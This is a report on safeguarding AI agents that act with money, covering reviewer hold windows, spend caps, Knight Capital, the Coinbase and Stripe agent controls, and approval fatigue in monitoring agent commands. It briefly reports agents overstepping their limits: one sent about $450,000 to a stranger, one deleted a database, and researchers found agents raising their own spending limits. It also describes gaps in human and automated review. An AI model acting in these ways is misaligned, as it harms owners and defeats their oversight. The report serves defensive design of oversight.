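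When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2000) explains that pilots tend to check whether the machine has done what they asked, but often don't look for additional changes. Similarly, an accounts agent could pay a real invoice and also replace the supplier's stored account number, and a reviewer who checked only the payment would miss the new number.

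In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots also did worse if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The low-trust result is surprising, because a suspicious pilot might be expected to check more. It is a reason to doubt that a company could fix poor reviews just by warning its staff not to trust the agent.

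In the research Olson reviews, people under time pressure use less of the available information, give more weight to the cues they consider most important, and tend to stick with one strategy. Olson's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The crew was short of time after accepting a last-minute change of approach. They entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but the computer matched the letter to a radio beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around. The crew took nearly a minute to realise this, about twice as long as the drone operators had to veto an action.

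Someone who notices that something is wrong can also spend the remaining time on the wrong problem. In another simulator study, some pilots failed to notice that an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, they looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was working properly. A reviewer could use up the cancellation window in the same way, for example by checking the amount on an invoice when the account number was forged.

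Thirty seconds is also short for an attentive reviewer of an agent's work. The median decision with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen took 33.2 seconds, so a 30-second window would close too soon for at least half of the decisions, even if the reviewer started reading at once. People would probably decide faster against a deadline, but the pilots' results suggest they would do so partly by checking less.

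People can act quickly once they have decided to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds for people working alongside web-browsing agents. These figures seem to cover only the intervention itself, so a cancellation window would also need to give people time to notice the problem and work out what was wrong.

### Is a required yes safer than a possible no?

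The evidence is mixed on whether requiring approval for every action works better than letting the system act unless someone vetoes it. Ruff and colleagues compared these approaches, called management by consent and management by exception, in two studies published in 2002 and 2004, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. In the 2002 study, management by consent produced better results than both management by exception and manual control. According to Cummings and Mitchell, the later study found no difference between consent and exception.

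Cummings and Mitchell criticise both studies for applying one level of automation to everything from steering the drones to choosing what to do with them. A benefit from automatic steering could therefore be mistaken for a benefit from the way the operator approved attacks.

The paper's experiment didn't compare requiring approval with allowing a veto, although its results seem to contradict the 2002 study. The group that received suggestions did worst in the busy session. The paper compares this group's work to management by consent, but the computer only suggested changes to the schedule, and the operators still fired the weapons themselves.

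The low scores seem to have come mostly from how operators used a button for asking headquarters to postpone an attack. Headquarters almost always agreed if the operator asked at least 15 minutes ahead, but never agreed at the last moment. Operators with the suggestion display kept asking anyway, neglected other drones while they did so, and often overlooked how one postponement would affect later targets.

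A company that lets reviewers extend a hold should let them do it with one click and without anyone else's agreement. Even then, a reviewer who extends every difficult payment will have more of them to review an hour later.

Based on these studies, a company has little reason to expect that making reviewers click "approve" will help them notice more mistakes. The larger benefit may be that no action goes ahead without a reviewer seeing it, because much of the drones' lost time came from operators not noticing.

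### Too early or too late

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) describe a dilemma for anyone who supervises by exception. They gathered four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock-up of a future radar screen. Under the proposed system, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. In one scenario, an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, near where two streams of traffic crossed.

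One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. Others replied that this would cause a scramble and might keep the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Taking control of only the nearest ones would leave them sharing the airspace with aircraft that were still choosing their own routes. A general warning wouldn't help much, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group never agreed, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all.

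Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify the disruption, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time left to solve the problem. An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because its designer still has to choose a threshold, which will typically trigger the alarm too early or too late. Experience may not remove it either. After a close call, controllers tend to step in sooner, but then they never find out whether they needed to.

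The study was small and exploratory, and its participants had no hard time limit. Real controllers would have to make the same choices while the aircraft moved.

A held payment avoids much of this dilemma. The controllers' options get worse as they collect evidence, but a reviewer can stop the accounts agent's $400 payment as completely in the ninth minute of the 10-minute hold as in the first. The company can also check afterwards whether a cancellation was right by asking the supplier if the invoice was genuine.

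Suppose the reviewer has one minute left and the supplier isn't answering the phone. The reviewer must either cancel with little evidence or let a possible forgery through. The payment program can prevent this by offering a button that pauses the countdown until the reviewer decides. The payment then needs the reviewer's approval, so a genuine supplier may have to wait.

Waiting does more harm with some other actions, such as bidding in an auction that is about to close or restarting a server that customers need. The longer the reviewer looks for evidence, the less the action is worth, much as in air traffic control.

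The dilemma is also stronger when someone watches an agent work without any holds, because each new step may build on an earlier mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that watching in real time can reveal mistakes early but is often more than users can keep up with. People may also disagree on when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), people reviewed a coding agent's run of 56 actions and marked where it needed intervention. Each marked between 6 and 15 actions, and their choices agreed only weakly. The comparison used a single run, so it is weak evidence of how much people would disagree on other tasks.

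Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a test of how web agents handle interruptions, cites research in which models did much worse after users interrupted their reasoning or changed the problem. Vetoing a held payment avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the agent reacts.

### Several agents and one reviewer

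In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do while they wait for agents, four participants described running several at once. One kept track of them by "skipping between conversations".

Better displays make people more comfortable supervising several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a dashboard for coding agents, the average number of agents participants felt comfortable supervising rose from 4.19 to 5.69 out of six. But people can feel comfortable and still miss errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

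In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) measured how a better display affected the work of five experienced drone operators. At first, the operators opened each drone's readings separately and compared them with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. The researchers then put all five drones on one screen and marked the abnormal readings. The time per drone fell to two minutes, and operators took an average of five seconds to detect a fault. Adding five more drones made no noticeable difference.

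But the new screen didn't help the operators find the cause of a fault, which had taken them 13 minutes on average. After further improvements, one person could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones but control only three. A dashboard might similarly help a reviewer notice one odd payment among hundreds, but the reviewer would still have to investigate odd payments one at a time while the time left to cancel the others ran down.

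Suppose the company now has several accounts agents, and at the end of the month they submit 30 payments at the same moment, each with a 10-minute hold. If a reviewer starts immediately and takes 33.2 seconds for each payment, they can check 18 before the holds expire. The other 12 go out unchecked. A 17-minute hold would have been long enough to check all 30.

A longer hold doesn't help if the agents submit more work every day than the reviewer can check. If twenty agents each submitted 50 payments a day, the reviewer would need more than nine hours to check all 1,000. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer could check about 870. The remaining 130 would either go out unread or join a backlog that grew every day.

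Some overloaded reviewers will glance at everything, but they might do better to check large payments and new account numbers properly. The results of two MIT operators suggest this, although two people are very little evidence. One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for almost five minutes, and missed six. Neglect is riskier with payments, because a neglected payment goes out when its hold expires, while a neglected drone mostly just circled. Checking selectively is therefore safer if the program keeps unread payments on hold.

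Adding a second reviewer is another option. In Porat and colleagues' studies, teams generally did better than one person with the same number of vehicles. But one person seemed to do better when the tasks were similar or covered overlapping areas, because team members had to spend effort coordinating. Two invoices from the same supplier should therefore probably go to the same reviewer, who is more likely to notice a duplicate.

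The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on how much of their work needs review, which a company can't predict from their accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a program that checks actions first could send a reviewer the cases it can't decide and state what evidence is missing. The reviewer could then start by looking for that evidence instead of spending part of the window working out what to check.

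The payment program can also limit how many holds are open at once. At 33.2 seconds per decision, a limit of 18 would let a reviewer who works without interruption reach every payment within 10 minutes. But if the reviewer left the room, the 18 payments would go out and 18 more could take their place. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. The payment program could similarly pause every countdown when it reaches the limit, until the reviewer returns.

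## How does a spend ceiling work, and what gets past it?

A spend ceiling keeps working when no reviewer is present. How well it protects the company depends on which payments the payment program adds together and whether it counts them in time.

### Caps on one payment, one day or any 24 hours

A cap on each payment is the best defence against a single enormous mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which a stranger asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A $1,000 cap on each payment would have stopped the transfer. But a forger who wants $9,000 from the accounts agent can get around its $2,000 cap by sending five invoices for $1,800 each.

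A fixed-period cap limits total spending between two set times, such as one midnight and the next. The count then returns to zero, so an agent that malfunctions across midnight can spend the full cap twice. Suppose the accounts agent, whose daily cap is $25,000, has paid nothing all Sunday and starts sending bad payments at 11:55 p.m. It can send 12 payments of $2,000 and one of $1,000 before midnight, and the same again just after. The company loses $50,000 in a few minutes.

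A rolling cap counts whatever the agent has spent in the past 24 hours. It doesn't reset at midnight, so the same fault can cause only $25,000 of spending. On a weekday, when the agent has already paid out its usual $20,000, the fault could cause $30,000 of spending under the fixed cap but only $5,000 under the rolling one. The rolling cap would then block further payments until the previous day's payments began to drop out of the count in the morning.

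Let B be the cap, P its period, and t the time from the start of a fault until someone stops the agent. The most the agent can spend is:

Fixed periods: B(⌈t/P⌉ + 1)

Rolling periods: B⌈t/P⌉

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proves the first bound for a proposed blockchain bank in which agents spend from their owners' accounts. A fault of length t can touch at most ⌈t/P⌉ + 1 periods, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, and the agent can spend at most B in each period. For the rolling cap, the fault can be divided into ⌈t/P⌉ stretches, none longer than P, and the agent can spend at most B in each.

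A week-long fault could therefore lead to spending of up to $200,000 under the fixed daily cap and $175,000 under the rolling one. The choice between them matters most for short faults, and it also affects how soon normal work can resume. If a fault uses up the $25,000 limit at 3:00 on Monday afternoon, the company can pay suppliers again from midnight under a fixed cap. Under a rolling cap, it has to wait until Tuesday afternoon unless someone raises the limit.

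Xiang and colleagues' full bound also includes the account balance, since the agent can't spend money the account doesn't hold. A company that keeps only $15,000 in the agent's account has a ceiling of $15,000 until somebody adds more.

### Refilling allowances and loss-triggered stops

A refilling allowance is restored gradually instead of all at once. The agent can spend up to a maximum C at once, and the allowance refills at a rate r until it reaches C again. Over a time t, the agent can spend at most C + rt.

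The accounts agent pays out about $2,500 an hour during an eight-hour day. The company could give it an allowance of $5,000 that refills by $2,500 an hour, only during those eight hours. The agent could still spend $25,000 in a day, but it would take the whole day.

| Ceiling | Most a 10-minute fault can spend | Most a seven-day fault can spend |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per payment, with no limit on the total | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
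| $25,000 per calendar day | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $25,000 per rolling 24 hours | $25,000 | $175,000 |
| $5,000, refilling by $2,500 an hour for eight hours a day | About $5,400 | $145,000 |

The refilling allowance does best in both columns, but it is the most likely to delay legitimate payments. If invoices came in at $4,500 an hour, the $5,000 would run out after two and a half hours, and suppliers who billed after that would have to wait for the refill.

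A loss-triggered stop blocks further trades based on how much the agent has lost instead of how much it has spent. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* gives an example in which the agent can place no more trades after a customer's portfolio falls by more than 5%, until the customer turns trading back on. Investments the agent has already bought can still fall further.

A loss-triggered stop works for trading because market prices show losses almost at once. The accounts office may not learn that an invoice was forged until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later, so the stop would come too late to prevent many similar payments.

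### Reserving money before the payment runs

Any cap on a total can fail if several payments run at once. Suppose the company runs ten copies of its accounts agent under one $25,000 cap. They have spent $24,000 between them, and each proposes a $1,000 payment at the same instant. If the program checks all ten against the recorded total before it updates that total, each payment seems to fit, so all ten go out and the day's spending reaches $34,000.

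Reserving the money for each payment, as PunkGo does for held actions, prevents this only if the program checks the limit and reserves the money in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. The first $1,000 payment then brings the total to $25,000, and the program refuses the other nine.

A spend ceiling also needs a rule for what happens to reserved money when a payment fails. In AgentBank, accepting a payment uses up part of the allowance, and cancelling the payment later doesn't restore it. This keeps the limit simple, but a few failed payments can leave too little for the next valid one. Restoring the allowance is safe only if the program has confirmed that the payment didn't go through. If the bank's reply never arrives, the bank may already have paid the supplier.

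In its instructions for agents that buy data, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase warns that retrying a payment request with a new identifier can place a second hold on the customer's money. If the agent doesn't know whether the first request went through, it should retry with the same identifier.

The cost of running a model is harder to reserve because nobody knows in advance exactly how much text it will produce. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a system that tracks what an agent uses and stops it when it reaches any of its limits. A program that checks spending only after each step can exceed the limit by the cost of that step, or by the cost of 20 steps if 20 are running at once. To avoid this, the program can reserve the most each step could cost and return what the step doesn't use.

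Ye and Tan also cite research in which models often exceeded a text budget set in their instructions when it was tight.

### Alerts and late bills

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025 an engineering team ran a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification in a loop for 11 days. The team discovered the loop when a $47,000 bill arrived. The system had no budget limit or live cost monitoring.

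If spending was steady, the loop cost about $178 an hour. An enforced $500 cap would have stopped it in under three hours, while an email alert at $500 would have worked only if somebody read it and acted.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* makes the same distinction for programs that use its models. When spending reaches the chosen amount, a spend alert sends a notification but lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Enforcement takes a little time, so spending can slightly exceed a hard limit.

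The name of a spending setting doesn't always show whether it blocks requests or lets them continue. The programmer Willison's post *OpenAI* quoted the settings screen for a new monthly project limit, under which requests above the limit would be rejected. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a contributor to OpenAI's forum quoted different wording, under which requests continued after a project had passed its monthly "budget". A company can check which applies by setting a very low limit on a test project and seeing whether requests fail.

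Google Cloud also offers both kinds. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a spend cap sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then pauses the chosen service for the rest of the month. It acts on estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear on a bill. Requests in progress still finish, storage charges continue, and the customer pays for any overrun.

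Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about 10 minutes for its Gemini models. At $178 an hour, a 10-minute delay would cost about $30, and a full-day delay about $4,300. At $1,000 a minute, a 10-minute delay would cost $10,000. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to pay. A safer margin is the fastest possible spending rate multiplied by the delay.

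### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, gives the details in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. A technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, which still contained an old program. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of that program that counted completed trades and had never retested the program.

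When 212 small customer orders reached that server, it kept sending new orders after filling the originals. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them).

The excess trades began to build up in the account with the $2 million limit. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged during heavy trading. Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

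Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made the old program run there too. An automatic stop would have given them time to investigate without losing more money. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000. The comparison is rough because orders already in the market could still have gone through after a stop.

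Knight also had limits for some of its trading groups, but they left out orders that were still waiting to trade, which is the same mistake as counting only completed payments. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but the router created the excess orders after that check. To avoid the same gap, the accounts agent's cap should count payments as they leave for the bank. A cap on incoming invoices would miss an agent that paid one invoice 50 times.

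The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to make brokers control such risks. It requires each broker to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. The controls must also check for orders that are too large, individually or over a short period, and for apparent duplicates. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

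Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule. The rule doesn't apply to a company paying its suppliers, but the accounts office could use the same checks. The SEC faulted Knight for relying on a monitoring tool that couldn't block an order. Similarly, a dashboard that only displays the agent's spending can't block a payment.

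### Coinbase's limits on trading agents

Coinbase began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the company announced a set of limits called Agent Controls on November 11. Customers can cap each order, cap the total over a rolling 24 hours, and set a loss-triggered stop.

Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order and refuse any that would exceed a limit. A limit of zero pauses all the agent's orders. The agent's orders have no cap unless the customer sets one.

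The spending limits don't apply when the agent closes a position. This is sensible, since a cap that blocked a sale could trap the customer in a falling investment. Cancelling an order is always possible too. But the limits also don't cover conversions and transfers between the customer's portfolios. Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it and doesn't include fees, so an order to buy at the market price can cost more than the cap. Coinbase refuses any order it can't value.

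A trading cap limits the value of an agent's orders, not the losses on them. An agent that places $10,000 of orders a day and loses 2% on each never exceeds a $10,000 daily cap, but it loses $200 a day until the loss-triggered stop takes effect or the customer intervenes.

Coinbase's agents can also buy market data through x402, a system for paying for individual web requests. Each payment can be at most $5, and the customer can set a lower maximum for a request. Neither maximum limits the day's total. Two hundred $5 payments would cost $1,000, though Coinbase says other account controls may apply. Coinbase suggests telling the agent how much it may spend on research, but warns that its servers don't enforce this instruction.

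Coinbase also recommends giving the agent a separate portfolio containing only what the customer is willing to risk. The portfolio's balance then caps the agent's trades. However, Coinbase describes data payments as coming from the customer's retail balance, so the separate portfolio may not limit those.

### Cards for agents

Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue payment cards to their agents. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that stop working after one use and cards that work only with certain kinds of business. An agent that books travel, for example, might have a card that works only with airlines and hotels. The agent can pay with the card details or with a token, a substitute for the card number that Stripe, Visa or Mastercard can create.

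The same guide says that a spending limit can cover a single charge or a "rolling period". But Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says that all date-based periods start at midnight UTC, which makes them fixed rather than rolling. Midnight UTC is 4:00 p.m. in California in winter, so a company there with a daily limit could get two days' worth of faulty charges within a few minutes, just before and after the reset.

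Stripe's running total can also be up to 30 seconds late. An agent that charged $50 every second could spend about $1,500 more than its limit before the total updated. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day unless someone sets a different one.

The final charge may be higher than the amount Stripe checked, as when a restaurant adds a tip. In Stripe's example, a business gets approval for $75 and then charges $92. The cardholder can dispute the extra $17, but the limit didn't prevent the charge. An owner who can't afford to exceed a limit should set it low enough to leave room for these additions.

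Before each purchase, Stripe can also ask the company's own program to approve the charge. By default, if the program doesn't respond within two seconds, the card's standard rules apply. That is enough time for the program to compare the merchant's name with the agent's task, but not for a person to read the request.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes another of the company's services, Link, in which the agent asks the customer to approve spending a certain amount at a certain seller. If the customer agrees, Link gives the agent a payment credential that works once. The approved amount is the ceiling for that purchase, but the customer has to answer a request every time.

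### Bad purchases within the budget

An agent can stay within its budget and still waste the money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Sellers asked 108 times for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again 52 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 27 tasks that mainly tested how it handled a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that mainly tested how it handled dishonest sellers.

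In one task, the agent could spend up to 2.4 cents. After 12 purchases, a seller asked Sonnet 5.5 and a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another tenth of a cent and spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and spent 2.2 cents in total. Sonnet spent less but failed the task because it paid twice for the filing. A lower cap on total spending would have stopped Opus before it stopped Sonnet.

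Other models did much better, and GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it met. Of the 141 recorded scams, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list, and a program can catch both by checking receipts and price lists. In the accounts office, the payment program could refuse a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number.

The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the models in the test. Each model did each task once, and the sums were tiny. The test shows that budget discipline and resistance to fraud are separate skills, but not how often an agent would pay a forged $400 invoice.

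In a second set of tasks from the same study, agents bought live data to answer financial questions, and the cap covered only the data. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20, so the cap covered about 0.3% of the total cost. Ye and Tan propose setting multiple limits, including on text processed, tool calls, searches, time and money, and stopping the agent when it reaches any one of them.

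### Small losses and separate budgets

A thief who gets the accounts agent to pay one forged $400 invoice a week takes $20,800 a year without coming near either cap. Lowering the daily cap would leave less room for forgeries on top of a normal day's payments, but it would also block more legitimate payments.

A rough calculation shows that lowering the cap can block legitimate payments much more often. Suppose the agent pays exactly 50 independent invoices a day, averaging $400 with a standard deviation of $300. The daily total then averages $20,000, with a standard deviation of about $2,100. The $25,000 cap is about 2.4 standard deviations above that average, so legitimate payments would reach it on about two working days a year. They would reach a $22,000 cap on about 43. Real invoices often arrive together at the end of the month, which would raise both figures.

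A cap for each supplier can be much tighter. If the cleaning firm normally charges $400 a month, the payment program can refuse to pay it more than $500 in any month. A forger who poses as the firm gets at most $500 a month, and the real firm's unpaid invoice may expose the fraud. The program could give new suppliers a small limit until someone has checked them.

An attacker can also use a cap to stop a company from paying its real suppliers, by sending enough fake invoices to use up the day's allowance. Separate limits for each supplier, or money set aside for essential bills, would reduce this risk.

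Caps on individual agents can still allow large combined spending. If 20 agents each have a daily cap of $25,000, together they can spend $500,000 in a day. One forged invoice sent to all of them might produce 20 bad payments, and no single agent's record would look unusual.

Ye and Tan's remedy is to require that the budgets an agent gives its helpers add up to no more than its own. An agent with $25,000 could give five helpers $5,000 each, but could not give a sixth anything without taking money back. They report no violations of this rule in their tests. The drawback is that one helper may run out while another has money left. A single shared budget avoids this, but it allows one faulty helper to use up everyone's money.

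Products differ in which spending they can count toward a single limit. OpenAI allows one hard limit for a whole organisation as well as limits for its projects. Stripe can apply one limit across all of a cardholder's cards. Each Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project, so a company using two services in each of ten projects would need 20 caps and would still have no enforced limit on its total spending.

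### Harm that a money limit doesn't measure

A spend ceiling doesn't stop harmful actions that cost nothing. The agent that deleted the coursework database could have done so under a spending limit of zero, and the same limit wouldn't prevent an agent from sending the payroll file to a stranger.

A company can set similar limits on how many emails an agent sends in an hour or how many rows it deletes. A limit of 20 emails an hour would stop an agent from spamming 50,000 customers. But these limits help only when the harm grows with the number of actions. A single email can disclose the payroll, so to prevent that, the company needs to restrict what the agent can read or whom it can email.

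A financial limit also counts only the owner's money. During the 45-minute Knight incident, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, but others got worse ones, and Knight's loss doesn't include theirs.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Coinbase's documentation says that users are "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing" trades, transfers and account changes made through agents. The Paypers reports that users also assume the risk for transactions their agents carry out. The new spending limits let customers reduce their possible losses, but they don't make Coinbase responsible for those losses.

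A customer may be able to recover some money if the seller caused the problem. The extra $17 in the Stripe case can be disputed because the business charged more than the cardholder had authorised. The original $75 is harder to recover. If the agent ordered the wrong part and the business delivered it as described, the customer may have to rely on the business's returns policy. A settled x402 payment is irreversible, so the customer would need the seller to agree to a refund. Coinbase also warns that a successful payment doesn't guarantee usable data.

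A written cap may make it easier to decide who is at fault for a bad payment. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes checking each payment against a previously registered limit and list of recipients, regardless of what the agent intended or who persuaded it. A $450,000 payment would clearly break a $1,000 cap. Paying a forged $400 invoice from an approved supplier would pass both checks, so the company would have no grounds for a claim under them.

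### Who can change the limit?

Researchers have found agents raising their own spending limits, so only the owner should be able to raise a limit, through an account the agent can't use.

Mercury's *Agent cards*, a guide from a financial services company, says an agent can spend up to its card's limit but can never raise the limit or create a new card. In AgentBank, only the account's owner can register or revoke an agent's permission to spend. Coinbase keeps its limits on its own servers and lets customers change them through an account protected by a password and two-factor authentication. That protection might fail if the customer lets a browser agent work in a window where the account is already open.

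An agent that can create payment cards may be able to raise its own spending limit. Stripe lets some businesses ask an agent to create cardholders and cards. An agent that could do both without approval might give itself a new allowance whenever the old one ran out. A company should not give permission to create cards to any agent that also spends money.

An agent can still ask for a higher limit, and the owner might agree without much thought. The payment program could delay each increase overnight, as the accounts office might delay payments to new accounts. Reductions can take effect at once, and any employee should be able to make them, since the worst likely result is a late payment.

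A temporary increase should also end on its own. When a Google Cloud customer lifts a spend cap that has taken effect, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. Someone who lifts it on the third of the month to finish one urgent job could leave the service without a cap for about four weeks.

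## What happens when people are asked to approve too often?

The more approval requests people see, the less carefully they read each one, and many users eventually tell the program to stop asking. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue, but it can't be the whole problem, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

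### Why repeated warnings lose their effect

People tend to respond less to a stimulus when it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a mental model of a warning and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If they match, the person pays less attention. Approval prompts are easy to tune out because the box and buttons look the same whether a command lists files or deletes them.

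Vance and colleagues tested this with 102 students, who downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day, but the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

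In the Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*, some of the students saw a warning whose appearance kept changing. Nearly 80% of them were still behaving safely at the end, compared with 55% of those who always saw the same design. It isn't clear that the advantage would last for a programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day.

A break of a day or more also helped, roughly doubling the odds that a student would refuse a risky app, though the estimate is imprecise. Each additional unchanging warning cut the odds by about 2.7%, so about 29 warnings, which the students took six days to see, would cancel the benefit of a break. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day from manual prompts. If the same figures applied to them, they could lose the benefit of a night's rest by midday.

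However, repeated warnings don't always fail. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to ordinary users. People ignored only 7% to 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites. They more often ignored certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. The rate for these was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

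In Chrome, people were quickest to dismiss the most common certificate warning, which was about an untrusted issuer. They continued past 82% of these warnings, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. They continued past 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but point out that dismissing a warning can also be an informed choice. Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites.

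Adding steps or background information did little to change people's minds. Of the Firefox users who had clicked twice to get past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third and final click. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If an approval prompt puts the important part of a preview behind a "details" link, most reviewers will probably not see it.

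### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse about 30 requests in every 1,000, probably including many that are safe but not what they wanted.

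An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that approves about 99% of the requests it reviews from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

An approval rate also depends on how often the program repeats a question. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one website after a warning but proceeds to another and visits it nine times. Firefox remembers the decision to proceed, so it shows two warnings and the person ignores one, or 50%. Chrome asks every time, so the person ignores nine out of ten, or 90%. A coding agent that asks before every run of the same harmless test would raise its user's approval rate in the same way.

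Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March and 97% in August. The rise could mean that users became less attentive, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that the mix of prompts changed. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may keep approving because they have a deadline, and warns tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

Some users also change how they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Their approval records alone would understate their involvement.

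### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

To measure attention, researchers need a request that everyone agrees a reviewer should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it.

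The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which judged the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16. Some commands therefore seem to have been hard for both to catch. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, but testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

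The automated reviewer did equally well at any point in a session, while the testers got worse. But fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the testers' poor result. If they had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved about 874. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

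The decline may have causes other than fatigue. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among testers who had already seen 50. Randomising when the dangerous command appeared would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

### Would developers be more careful with their own work?

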